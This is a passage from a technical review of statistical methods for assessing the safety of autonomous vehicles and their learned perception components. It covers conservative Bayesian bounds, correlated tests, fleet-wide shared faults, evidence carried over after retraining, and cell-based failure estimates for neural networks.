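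The corrected figure is still above the white-box figure, so his broader point still holds. CBI guarantees a result over all priors for one fixed pfm, but a change in the profile changes the pfm.

His comparison after two accidents is less reliable. He reports the same black-box confidence after two accidents in 500 miles as after none. This cannot be right, because that is a rate of 4 accidents per 1,000 miles, well above the prior mean. A rough calculation puts the black-box mean at about 0.0025, so the black-box forecast would get worse too.

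The white-box calculation also makes a strong assumption, which Popov acknowledges. It treats the five accident rates as independent, so an accident in rain does not change the estimate for dry roads. But a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions. In the companion paper, he allows for positive correlation between the rates, and high values of the overall pfm become more probable because the rates may all be high together.

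### What an operational design domain leaves open

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions that a safety claim has to cover, but it does not specify how often each occurs. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the description of the ODD. He asks engineers only for the probabilities of single attributes and for rules about how they depend on one another, for instance that summer is warmer than winter, and an algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities. Asking engineers for the probability of every combination would be impractical, since ten attributes with five values each have nearly 10 million combinations.

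Those rules can matter a great deal. If 5% of miles have snow and 40% are in the dark, between 0% and 5% of all miles could be both snowy and dark. Assuming that snow and darkness are independent gives 2%.

Rare combinations of conditions can account for most of the pfm for deaths. Suppose one mile in a million combines low sun, a wet road and a stopped fire engine, and the car has a 1% chance of killing someone on such a mile. This adds 10⁻⁸ to the pfm, nearly as much as the 2013 death rate for human drivers. In 10 million miles of ordinary driving, the car would encounter the combination about ten times, and there would be only a 10% chance of a death on those miles.

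Testers who knew about this combination could stage it safely. About 300 staged encounters without a failure would support a bound of 1% on the probability of failure per encounter, with 95% classical confidence. Ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles to produce as many encounters. The testers would still need to know how often the combination occurs on the road, because if it occurred once in 100,000 miles rather than once in a million, its contribution to the pfm would be ten times as large.

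Testers cannot stage a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of, and such a combination may go unnoticed within a broad category. Popov's calculation assumes that every mile within a condition has the same failure probability. Salako and Muhammad use much narrower categories. In one example, a safety monitor's record covers a single software version at junctions with traffic lights, on dry city streets by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second leaves this category and may return a moment later. Narrow categories make a constant failure probability more believable, but leave less evidence for each category.

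Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in training or testing. If only the shares of known conditions change, an assessor can correct the pfm by reweighting the failure rates for those conditions. If the inputs within a condition change, as when electric scooters appear on streets where the system has never encountered them, the old failure rate for that condition may no longer apply, and reweighting cannot correct it.

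The car must also detect when it leaves its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) builds a safety argument for automated trucks in which the truck must classify the conditions correctly and then compare them with what its ODD permits. One suggested check measures how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. Suppose heavy snow lies outside the ODD but occurs on one mile in a thousand, and the truck fails to detect it on 5% of those miles. It would then drive one mile in 20,000 in undetected heavy snow. If one in a thousand of those undetected miles ended in a serious crash, this would add 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the pfm, more than four times the rate of serious crashes in Waymo's record.

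Under the usual rule, a crash outside the ODD does not count against the safety claim. Popov points out that if the car fails to detect that it has left the ODD, it may record the miles and accidents that follow under a permitted condition, which also corrupts the data. A claim that covers passengers for the whole journey has to include the chance that the car fails to detect that it has left the ODD or fails to stop safely.

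Even a well-measured profile can change with the seasons, the growth of a fleet or the habits of its riders. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes the exact profile of a program as difficult or impossible to know before release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes updating the profile during operation and recalculating the risk. With a uniform prior, a class of inputs that makes up a share w of use and has passed t tests without failure contributes w/(t + 2) to the risk.

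A hypothetical detector has passed 9,998 demands by day and 998 by night. If 5% of its use is at night, its expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1.45 in 10,000. If night use grows to 50%, the expected pfd rises to 5.5 in 10,000, although the detector has not changed. About 4,300 further clean demands at night would return the expected pfd to 1.45 in 10,000. This kind of correction works for gradual changes that somebody measures. Run-time detectors for unfamiliar inputs may reveal other changes, though they also make errors. A deliberate move to a new city or software version needs a separate argument.

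### How correlation weakens a clean record

Independence is harder to defend for a car than for a reactor's protection system, because driving conditions persist from one mile to the next. Earlier work on conventional software found that a system's inputs can enter a region where the program fails and stay there for some time. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make another failure more likely.

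The number of independent trials in a log depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Salako and Muhammad call independence between successive decisions of their safety monitor "only approximate, at best". If the monitor made ten decisions a second, their invented log of 50,000 decisions would cover only 83 minutes. Many decisions would concern the same vehicle as the decision a tenth of a second earlier, so the log would contain far fewer than 50,000 independent trials.

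Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of correlated trials that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters. The overall probability of failure is x, and the probability that one failure is followed by another is λ. Since the overall probability must stay at x, the probability of a failure straight after a success has to be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The correlation between successive outcomes is

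ρ = (λ − x)/(1 − x).

It is zero when λ = x, which is the independent case. The probability of n trials without a failure works out as

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − ρ)x]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a long run without failures, n correlated trials therefore provide about as much evidence as (1 − ρ)n independent ones. The reactor test that required 4,603 failure-free demands would require about 5,100 if ρ were 0.1, 9,200 if it were 0.5 and 46,000 if it were 0.9. With perfect correlation, a system either passes every test or fails every one, so a system with x = 10⁻⁴ would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

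A mild correlation of known strength is thus a minor problem, but an assessor usually does not know the strength, and even a small probability of very strong correlation can undermine a claim. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has a complete prior for the pfd and assigns a probability of 5% to positive correlation, 5% to negative correlation and 90% to independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation makes no visible difference.

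*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the complete prior with the assessor's confidence that the system meets an engineering target and their probabilities for positive and negative correlation between runs. In one example, the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the system completes 100,000 runs without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure probability at 99% confidence is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A prior probability of 0.35% for positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1.

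The figures fit a prior confidence of about 70% that the system meets its target. A system that only just meets it has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 clean runs, so its weight after those runs is about 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. The worst prior assigns the 0.35% to a perfectly correlated system whose failure probability is just above the bound. Such a system almost always passes, so its weight stays near 0.0035. That is about 1.3% of the total, more than the 1% doubt that 99% confidence allows. If the prior probability were 0.25% instead of 0.35%, this share would be just under 1%, and the bound would be only about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

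The next table applies the same theorem to a claimed bound of 10⁻⁴. The assessor is 70% confident that the system meets the target failure probability, which is 10⁻⁵ in the first two result columns and zero in the last.

| Clean runs | Certain of independence | 1% chance of positive correlation | 1% chance of positive correlation, target of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
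| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 98.6% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 98.6% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.6% |

Confidence collapses in the middle column because a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly fail within a million runs, and the assessor has not allowed for the probability being much lower. A fault-free system would survive, so confidence does not collapse in the last column, but it cannot reach 100% because further clean runs never distinguish a fault-free system from one whose runs are perfectly correlated.

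The 0.3% reflects the assessor's lost confidence in x, the failure probability before any outcome is known, rather than doubt about the next run. In Klotz's model, a perfectly correlated system that has succeeded once will never fail, so a long run without failures is strong evidence that the next run will succeed. The lost confidence in x matters if the tests were all easy, or if the procedure that checks the answers cannot detect a failure, which are two of the explanations that Salako and Zhao offer. In either case, testing would look perfect however long it continued, while actual use might go badly. The doubt is therefore more about whether the tests represent use at all than about whether failures cluster on the road.

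For that reason, observing a few failures can eventually help. They prove that the system does not always pass and that the checking procedure can detect at least some failures. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then grow towards certainty with enough further failure-free runs, though each failure greatly increases the number of runs needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the prior probability of positive correlation is at least as large as the confidence in the engineering target, a few isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence at zero forever.

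In Klotz's model, each outcome depends only on the previous one, and the strength of that dependence is constant, so the model cannot represent seasonal hazards such as winter storms. It also fits fatal crashes poorly, because a car does not normally keep driving after one. The model is mainly useful for checking whether an assessor's conclusion changes when independence becomes slightly doubtful. If it does, the assessor needs evidence that the tests were representative and that somebody would have noticed a failure, which more failure-free runs of the same kind will not provide.

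### Many copies of one model

Cars that run the same software share its faults. If a release has a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 cars running it have a fault. Adding their miles together is still reasonable, because each car has the same failure probability in the same conditions. The total becomes misleading when the cars meet the same conditions at the same time.

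Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each drive 150 miles a day for 90 days. Their record covers 13.5 million miles but only 90 days of weather. If a dangerous kind of ice storm occurs on one day in 200 on average, there is a 64% chance that the record contains no such storm. Doubling the fleet would double the miles but would not change that probability.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If the outcomes of any two cars in the same period have correlation r, then m cars provide about as much information about the average failure rate as

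m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent cars. With r = 0.01, 1,000 cars are worth about 91, and no fleet of any size is worth more than 100. For rare failures this correlation is larger than it looks. It means that when one car fails, any other car has about a 1% chance of failing in the same period.

Shared conditions also concentrate harm in short periods. If each car had a 1% chance of crashing on the day of the storm, the fleet would have about ten crashes that day and perhaps none for months before it. Averaged over time, those crashes would add only about one crash in three million miles to the pfm.

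When a shared fault is found, operators often have to act on every copy of the system. Popov cites Waymo's voluntary recall of its whole robotaxi fleet after an accident in Phoenix, and the worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX for almost two years after two crashes. He suggests that manufacturers could warn or stop only those cars whose driving conditions make them exceed the safety limit. That would work for a known risk confined to certain conditions. After an unexplained failure, nobody yet knows which conditions trigger the fault, so a car that drives in easy conditions may be just as exposed as the one that crashed.

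## Carrying past evidence over to retrained systems, new places and longer operation

When developers retrain a car's perception network, or an operator moves an unchanged car to another city, the miles already driven come from a different system or setting. The strict response is to reset the mileage count to zero. IEC 61508 in effect requires this, because it accepts "proven in use" evidence only from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think a critic could reasonably call this rule too harsh. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process that the assessor wants to predict. But small changes seldom make a system far less safe, so the record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

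Assessors usually justify carrying evidence over from an old system to a new one by claiming that the new one is no worse. The US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to its predecessor. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues were surprised that nobody seemed to have put such claims into mathematical form or studied what they imply.

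### Confidence in the old car and confidence in the change

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reports the worst result that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. In their 2020 vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues extended it to two unknown failure rates, the car's probability of failure per mile (pfm) in the old setting and its pfm in the new setting, which can be a new city or software version. The assessor has confidence θ that the old pfm is no higher than the engineers' goal, ε, and confidence φ that the new pfm is no higher than the old one. The assessor is also certain that neither pfm is below some tiny floor. The claim is that the new pfm is at most p.

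If θ + φ is greater than 1, the worst prior has three points.

| Old pfm | New pfm | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| the floor | just above p | 1 − φ |

After a clean miles in the old setting and b in the new one, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(a + b) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b], where G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(a + b).

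The old miles are evidence against the possibility that the car was inadequate all along, because an inadequate car would probably have had a fatal accident by now. But the old car could have been nearly perfect and the new one inadequate, and only miles in the new setting can provide evidence against that.

The vehicle example keeps the earlier goal and claim, with θ = 0.9, so 69 million clean miles are enough in the old setting at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues report that the new setting then needs no further miles if φ = 1, about 19 million if φ = 0.99, and around 170 million if φ = 0.8. The formula gives 177 million for φ = 0.8, and it gives the following requirements for other old records.

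| Clean miles in the old setting | New miles, φ = 1 | New miles, φ = 0.99 | New miles, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | none | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | none | none | 161 million |
| 10 billion | none | none | 258 million |
| 100 billion | none | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

With φ = 0.8, the assessor would do better to ignore the old record and assess the new setting from scratch over 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues explain that an assessment from scratch starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its goal in the new setting, whereas θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.8 together guarantee only 70%. An assessor who can defend 90% for the new setting directly should state it as a separate belief.

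In the last rows of the table, a longer clean record raises the requirement. A car that exactly met its goal would have about 11 deaths in 100 billion miles, so a record of that length without a death is strong evidence that the old car was much better than its goal. In the worst prior, only a nearly perfect old car fits such a record, and its successor is inadequate. The original doubt of 1% or 20% therefore grows until it dominates. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that a superb old system implies a poor new one, since experience would not usually support it. They advise an assessor who gets such a result to look for evidence that the stated beliefs left out. The effect is also unlikely to arise in practice, since with φ = 0.99 it begins at about 14 billion miles driven by the old car.

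The limit is more serious if φ is no greater than 1 − θ, because the guaranteed confidence is then zero and no number of clean miles can raise it. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the 10% belief in "no worse" might apply only to the cases in which the old car missed its goal. In the other 90%, the old car would meet its goal but the new one would be worse by an unknown amount. The stated beliefs therefore allow a zero probability that the new car is adequate, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. The same is true when θ and φ are both 0.5.

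When updates are frequent, evidence from the previous release adds little confidence even if φ is high. Suppose two successive releases each drive 40 million miles without a death. Assessing the newer release alone with θ = 0.9 gives 93% confidence. Applying θ = 0.9 to the older release and using both records gives 95% confidence if φ = 0.99 and 80% if φ = 0.8.

### What "no worse" leaves open

Littlewood and colleagues start with an extreme case in which the assessor knows the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) exactly. Confidence φ that the new system is no worse then means confidence φ that its pfd is at most that figure, so the calculation is the same as for the reactor software with a single stated belief. If the old pfd is one in 10,000 and φ is 0.99, the worst-case mean pfd for the new system is about one in 100 before testing, but about 4% above the old figure after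 1,000 demands without a failure.

They also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, which can look cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be fault-free or to fail once in ten demands, and the new one completes 100 demands without a failure. With the old distribution as the prior, the mean pfd is about 3 in a million, because a system that fails once in ten demands would almost certainly have failed during the test. But the improvement may have made the fault harder to find without removing it, for example by reducing one failure in ten demands to one in 100. A system with that fault would have a 37% chance of passing the test, and the mean pfd would be 2.7 in 1,000, about a thousand times higher.

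The meaning of φ also depends on the evidence for it. If a supplier builds the new system with better methods, the evidence concerns the methods in general, so an unusually good old system may still be better than its replacement. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, however good the old one was. Salako and colleagues model the two situations differently, and once the old record is very long, the stronger belief in the second situation requires the fewest new tests.

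In the vehicle example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its goal in each of two cities. Assessing the new city alone would take 75.5 million clean miles. With φ = 0.95, the old city's record can cut this to about 17 million, but only after 460 million clean miles there. With φ = 0.8, the requirement is at least 87 million, and it is the same with φ = 0.9. The assessor has a 10% doubt that the car meets its goal in the new city. When φ is 0.9 or less, all of that doubt can fall on cases where the car was nearly perfect in the old city, and clean miles there cannot reduce it.

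Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) extended this work in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. According to Salako and Muhammad, later research also adds a prior probability of fault-freeness, which can make evidence from before the change more useful when there is little from after it.

### Evidence after retraining

For an ordinary bug fix, Salako and colleagues would limit φ according to how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. A programmer who changes one branch of a program can often show that most inputs never reach it. But retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses for every image, so it can change the network's output for any image. Keeping a verified safety monitor helps, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a changed network makes different mistakes, which the monitor may handle less well.

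A retrained system can improve on average but become more dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary pedestrians and 1 in 100 people lying in the road, who make up 0.1% of demands. After retraining, it misses 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. Its overall pfd has fallen by 46%, but it misses people lying in the road five times as often. If those misses cause most of the deaths, the new version will cause many more deaths even though it is no worse on overall pfd. The assessor therefore has to define φ for the same event as the final claim.

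Zhao and colleagues suggest libraries of regression tests, accelerated testing in simulators before each release, and verification that training respects safety constraints. A regression library works well for known situations. If the retrained detector passes 3,000 representative cases that the old one handled correctly, the tester has 95% classical confidence that it fails on at most one such case in 1,000. That bound is far too weak to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles without evidence about how often misses lead to deaths. The tests also give no information about situations missing from the library.

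A developer could estimate φ directly from its own update history. Under a uniform prior, 98 successive updates that each left the car no worse would justify φ = 0.99 for the next one. But the developer would have to know that none of the 98 had raised the death rate, and few releases are driven far enough to show that. Injury crashes could provide a faster check if updates that increase deaths usually increase injuries too. Without such a link, φ = 0.99 is expert judgement, and the choice matters. In the table, after 69 million old miles, using 0.8 instead of 0.99 adds nearly 160 million miles to the driving required.

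### Extending a clean record step by step

Past operation can also support a claim about the same system's next period of operation. Operators commonly run a few vehicles first, and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give this practice a mathematical basis. They require a high probability of no mishap over a limited future period, rather than evidence that the accident rate is below some very low figure, and recalculate that probability as the system operates longer without a mishap.

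The calculation uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case for a system with prior probability q of being fault-free to find how much future operation a failure-free record supports.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | q needed for 90% chance of no mishap | q needed for 95% | q needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
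| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A modest extension therefore needs much less prior confidence than the result it delivers, whereas a hundredfold extension needs nearly as much.

In one example, five vehicles doing a limited job in a controlled place, such as a mine, run for 24 months without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With q = 0.92, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation at 95% confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate that much operation. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches 600 vehicle-months in about ten months, although its mishap-free operation by then will justify a further extension. If the factory instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period never drops below 15.4 months.

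The method assumes that demands are independent, that future demands resemble past ones, and that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may well hold in a mine or factory, but they do not expect them to hold for long on public roads, where developers upgrade cars frequently. To continue after an upgrade, the operator needs an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. Bishop and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future research.

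They also do not expect much confidence that a car for public roads is free of faults. For its early testing they substitute 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which they describe as near the human average. Over a short test, such a low rate is almost equivalent to zero. If the developer requires a 90% chance of no mishap, a clean record supports three times as much future operation as past operation. One car that drives 10,000 kilometres without a mishap in the first month justifies running three cars in the second month and nine in the third. If no mishap occurs, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. Treating the rate as zero is acceptable for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

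A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. But a car that exactly meets that target has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. The method therefore eventually stops working for acceptable cars as well as bad ones. Repairing the car does not automatically restore the argument, because attempts to remove faults from a learned system may make its pfd rise and fall with no clear downward trend.

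### Who bears the risk of the test

An early version of the proposal, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), describes the common practice as limited operation "in the hope that mishap-free operation will confirm one's confidence in its safety". The ethical objection is that this puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their consent, while most of the commercial benefit goes to the developer.

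In the road example, the next 39 vehicle-months come to 390,000 kilometres. Average human drivers, at 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre, would have about a 0.4% chance of an accident over that distance. The method guarantees only that the vehicles' chance is at most 10%. The true risk may be far lower, but a regulator who accepted that guarantee as sufficient could be exposing the public to about 25 times the human risk. The first month is even harder to justify, because there is no earlier accident-free driving to count as evidence and the case depends entirely on the prior belief.

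The reply is that nobody can establish the safety of such cars before they operate, and controlling the growth of the fleet limits the harm if the prior belief was wrong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2023) notes that people may accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents but are uneasy about uncertainty in that probability. Bootstrapping makes the uncertainty explicit, so a public authority can set the limit and demand safety drivers or low speeds in the first stages, but it does not settle whether the people exposed to the risk have been treated fairly.

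Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, warn against transferring risk from one group to another even when the net risk falls. Koopman (2023) imagines automated cars that halve road deaths but kill only pedestrians and never harm their owners. A bootstrapping calculation that counts every mishap alike would not reveal this shift. Setting separate limits for pedestrians and passengers would reveal it, but would require a longer test.

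### Why fewer human take-overs do not show that a car is safer

During road tests, a safety driver usually sits in the car and takes over when it fails or seems about to. Developers have to report these take-overs, called *disengagements*. Disengagements are much more frequent than serious crashes, so trends in them soon become visible. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. They recommend using the results to plan tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

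Many disengagements have little to do with danger. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. In other cases, neither the driver nor the car notices a real hazard, and only luck prevents a crash. The disengagement rate also depends on the driver's attention, which may fade as the car improves. If a car needs rescuing once in 1,000 miles and the driver fails one time in 1,000, it crashes once per million miles. If it later needs rescuing only once in 10,000 miles, but a less attentive driver fails one time in 50, disengagements fall by about 90% while crashes double. Treating the rate as a measure of safety would also reward developers for discouraging take-overs.

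Even a perfect count of dangerous situations would not justify extrapolating the trend across an update. Suppose nine updates each halve the failure rate and the tenth multiplies it by ten. The rate is still about fifty times lower than at the start, but a model fitted to the first nine updates would predict another halving. Its forecast for the current version would be a twentieth of the true rate until enough new failures had been observed to correct it. Extrapolation would be sound if every update made the car safer, but Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet devised an argument for this and that doing so may be infeasible.

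They do think the trend can legitimately be used as a source of prior belief, combined with the current version's own record. Analysts would first have to remove the harmless take-overs and add the hazards that nobody noticed. They would also have to check that the model's "99% confidence" forecasts had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

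## Evidence about the learned component itself

Engineers can examine a retrained network before it has driven any miles. They can test its outputs on inputs close to known images and prove properties of its behaviour in small regions of its input space. Once it is running, they can also check for inputs unlike its training data. Zhao and colleagues proposed a framework for neural networks that uses such evidence to justify a partial prior, such as an upper limit on the mean probability of failure on demand (pfd), and then updates it with operational data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that could supply the numbers for such a prior.

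### Dividing the input space into cells

A network is *robust* around an image if small changes to the pixels don't change the label the network assigns. A network that labels every image "dog" is robust around every image but unreliable, so Dong and colleagues estimate how often the label is correct after small changes.

They divide the input space into m cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same true label. If Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the network mislabels an input from that cell, then

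pfd = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

This is the weighted sum used earlier for driving conditions, with thousands of tiny cells in place of a few broad conditions.

Dong and colleagues' main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network learns to classify points in a unit square. If the points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red light green would be dangerous, while labelling a green light red would only be inconvenient, but they count both kinds of error. The estimate takes four steps.

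1. *Choose the cell size.* They look at how close points with different labels come to each other and choose cells 0.004 wide, slightly less than the separation they find. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. *Estimate the share of use in each cell.* Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every data point and adds the bumps together. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ. Repeating this on resampled data shows how uncertain Opᵢ is.
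3. *Estimate the error rate in each cell.* They draw random points from the cell, run the network on them and count the errors. A labelled data point in the cell supplies the true label. If the cell contains points with different labels, λᵢ is set to 1. If it contains no data, they take as true whichever label the network itself gives most often there.
4. *Combine the cells.* They add up the products and carry the uncertainty through.

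For a single cell, the variance of the product is

λᵢ²·Var(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ²·Var(λᵢ) + Var(Opᵢ)·Var(λᵢ).

Suppose a cell accounts for 2% of use (standard deviation 0.4 percentage points) and the network mislabels 10% of its inputs (standard deviation 3 percentage points). The cell then adds 0.002 to the pfd, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Dong and colleagues add the variances of all the cells and take the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations as a 97.5% upper bound on the pfd.

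Formal verification can replace the sampling in the third step. If a verifier proves that the network is correct on 60% of a cell, the assessor can cautiously count the other 40% as errors.

### An upper bound below the test error

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two synthetic datasets of the same kind, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on test set | Estimated pfd | 97.5% upper bound |
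|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In all three cases, the upper bound is lower than the error on the test set. Dong and colleagues explain that these networks are very robust and that their estimate accounts for how the network will be used. But the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if the test points do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pfd. With a pfd of 0.49%, a test of 1,000 points would produce about five errors. The observed rate implies 18, which would occur in only a few such tests in a million.

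The method labels each empty cell by a vote among the network's own predictions, which probably explains much of the gap. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats the wrong label as true and estimates the cell's error as zero. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but they accept that this assumption fails in regions where the network performs really badly, which are the regions a safety assessor most needs to find. Even 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty. The cells with data are also a favourable sample if the network was trained on those data points.

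The gap between estimate and bound is narrow because the errors in all the cells are treated as independent, which they cannot be, since the shares of use must add up to 1. In the Siemens example, the smoothing width of the density estimate is 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so an error in one cell's share extends to its neighbours. If all the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger (the square root of 62,500), which would raise the bound to about 0.7%. That is still well below the test error of 1.8%, so correlation alone does not explain why the bound is lower than the test error.

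The published bounds fit the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the bound for the Siemens example is about 0.9%, half the test error.

### What happens with real images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would give about 10²³⁶ cells.

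For images, Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They estimate how often images from each region of this compressed space occur in use. Then they pick stored images at random, test the original network on slightly altered versions of each, and average the error rates, giving more weight to images from regions that occur more often.

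The weighting appears to count the profile twice. Suppose 90% of use is by day and 10% by night, and the two kinds of image take up equal volumes of the compressed space. A stored set of 100 images that follows the profile has 90 from day and 10 from night. If each day image also gets nine times the weight of a night image, the night images carry only 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%. The estimate is then too optimistic if the network performs worse at night. An unweighted average over the stored images would already reflect the profile.

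The method also never tests regions that contain no stored image. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the changes alter each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range, so the tested regions would contain almost no new photographs except near-copies of stored ones. An assessor could check this by collecting new images from operation. If 3,000 of them all fell inside tested regions, the assessor could conclude with 95% classical confidence that at most about one input in 1,000 falls outside, and could count all of those inputs as errors. If most of the new images fell outside, as seems likely, the estimate would describe little more than the network's behaviour near stored images.

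That is still useful for comparing networks. *Adversarial training* trains a network on images deliberately altered to mislead it. It lowered the estimated pfd for the digits, the photographs and the object detector of a simulated underwater robot. For a wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, it cut the detector's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of accuracy this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

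An assessor who uses the cell estimate as a prior should therefore test it against new data. If they accept the Siemens result as 97.5% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.49%, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 180 correct answers in a row to reach 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 1%. The classical test requires 459. If the true pfd were 1.8%, as the test set suggests, the network would have only a 4% chance of answering all 180 inputs correctly, so the test would probably show that the prior was too optimistic.

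### From one image to one encounter

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) links errors on single images to failures of the whole system. In its example, a neural network detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if the aircraft comes too close to one.

Pai starts from the consequences of a failure. The pilots are also looking for signs, so a failure to warn them counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system allotted 4 failures per 10,000 flights to missed signs. A flight encounters two signs on average, so the target becomes 2 failures per 10,000 encounters.

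In each encounter, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability q and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target allows q to be as high as about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 encounters, a quarter of the target.

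A detector that misses one sign image in ten thus appears to produce a system that misses one sign in 20,000. This improvement, a factor of about 2,000, depends entirely on the images being independent. The system can first detect a sign from 85 metres. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for all 12 images. Glare, dirt on the sign or an awkward viewing angle will hardly change in that time.

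If the network always missed either all 12 images or none, the system would fail in one encounter in ten, 500 times the target. Much weaker dependence also invalidates the calculation. Suppose glare affects 2% of encounters, and the network misses 90% of the images in those encounters and 8.4% in the rest. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails in nearly every encounter with glare, so its failure rate is about 2%, a hundred times the target. To meet the target, glare would have to occur in fewer than one encounter in 5,000.

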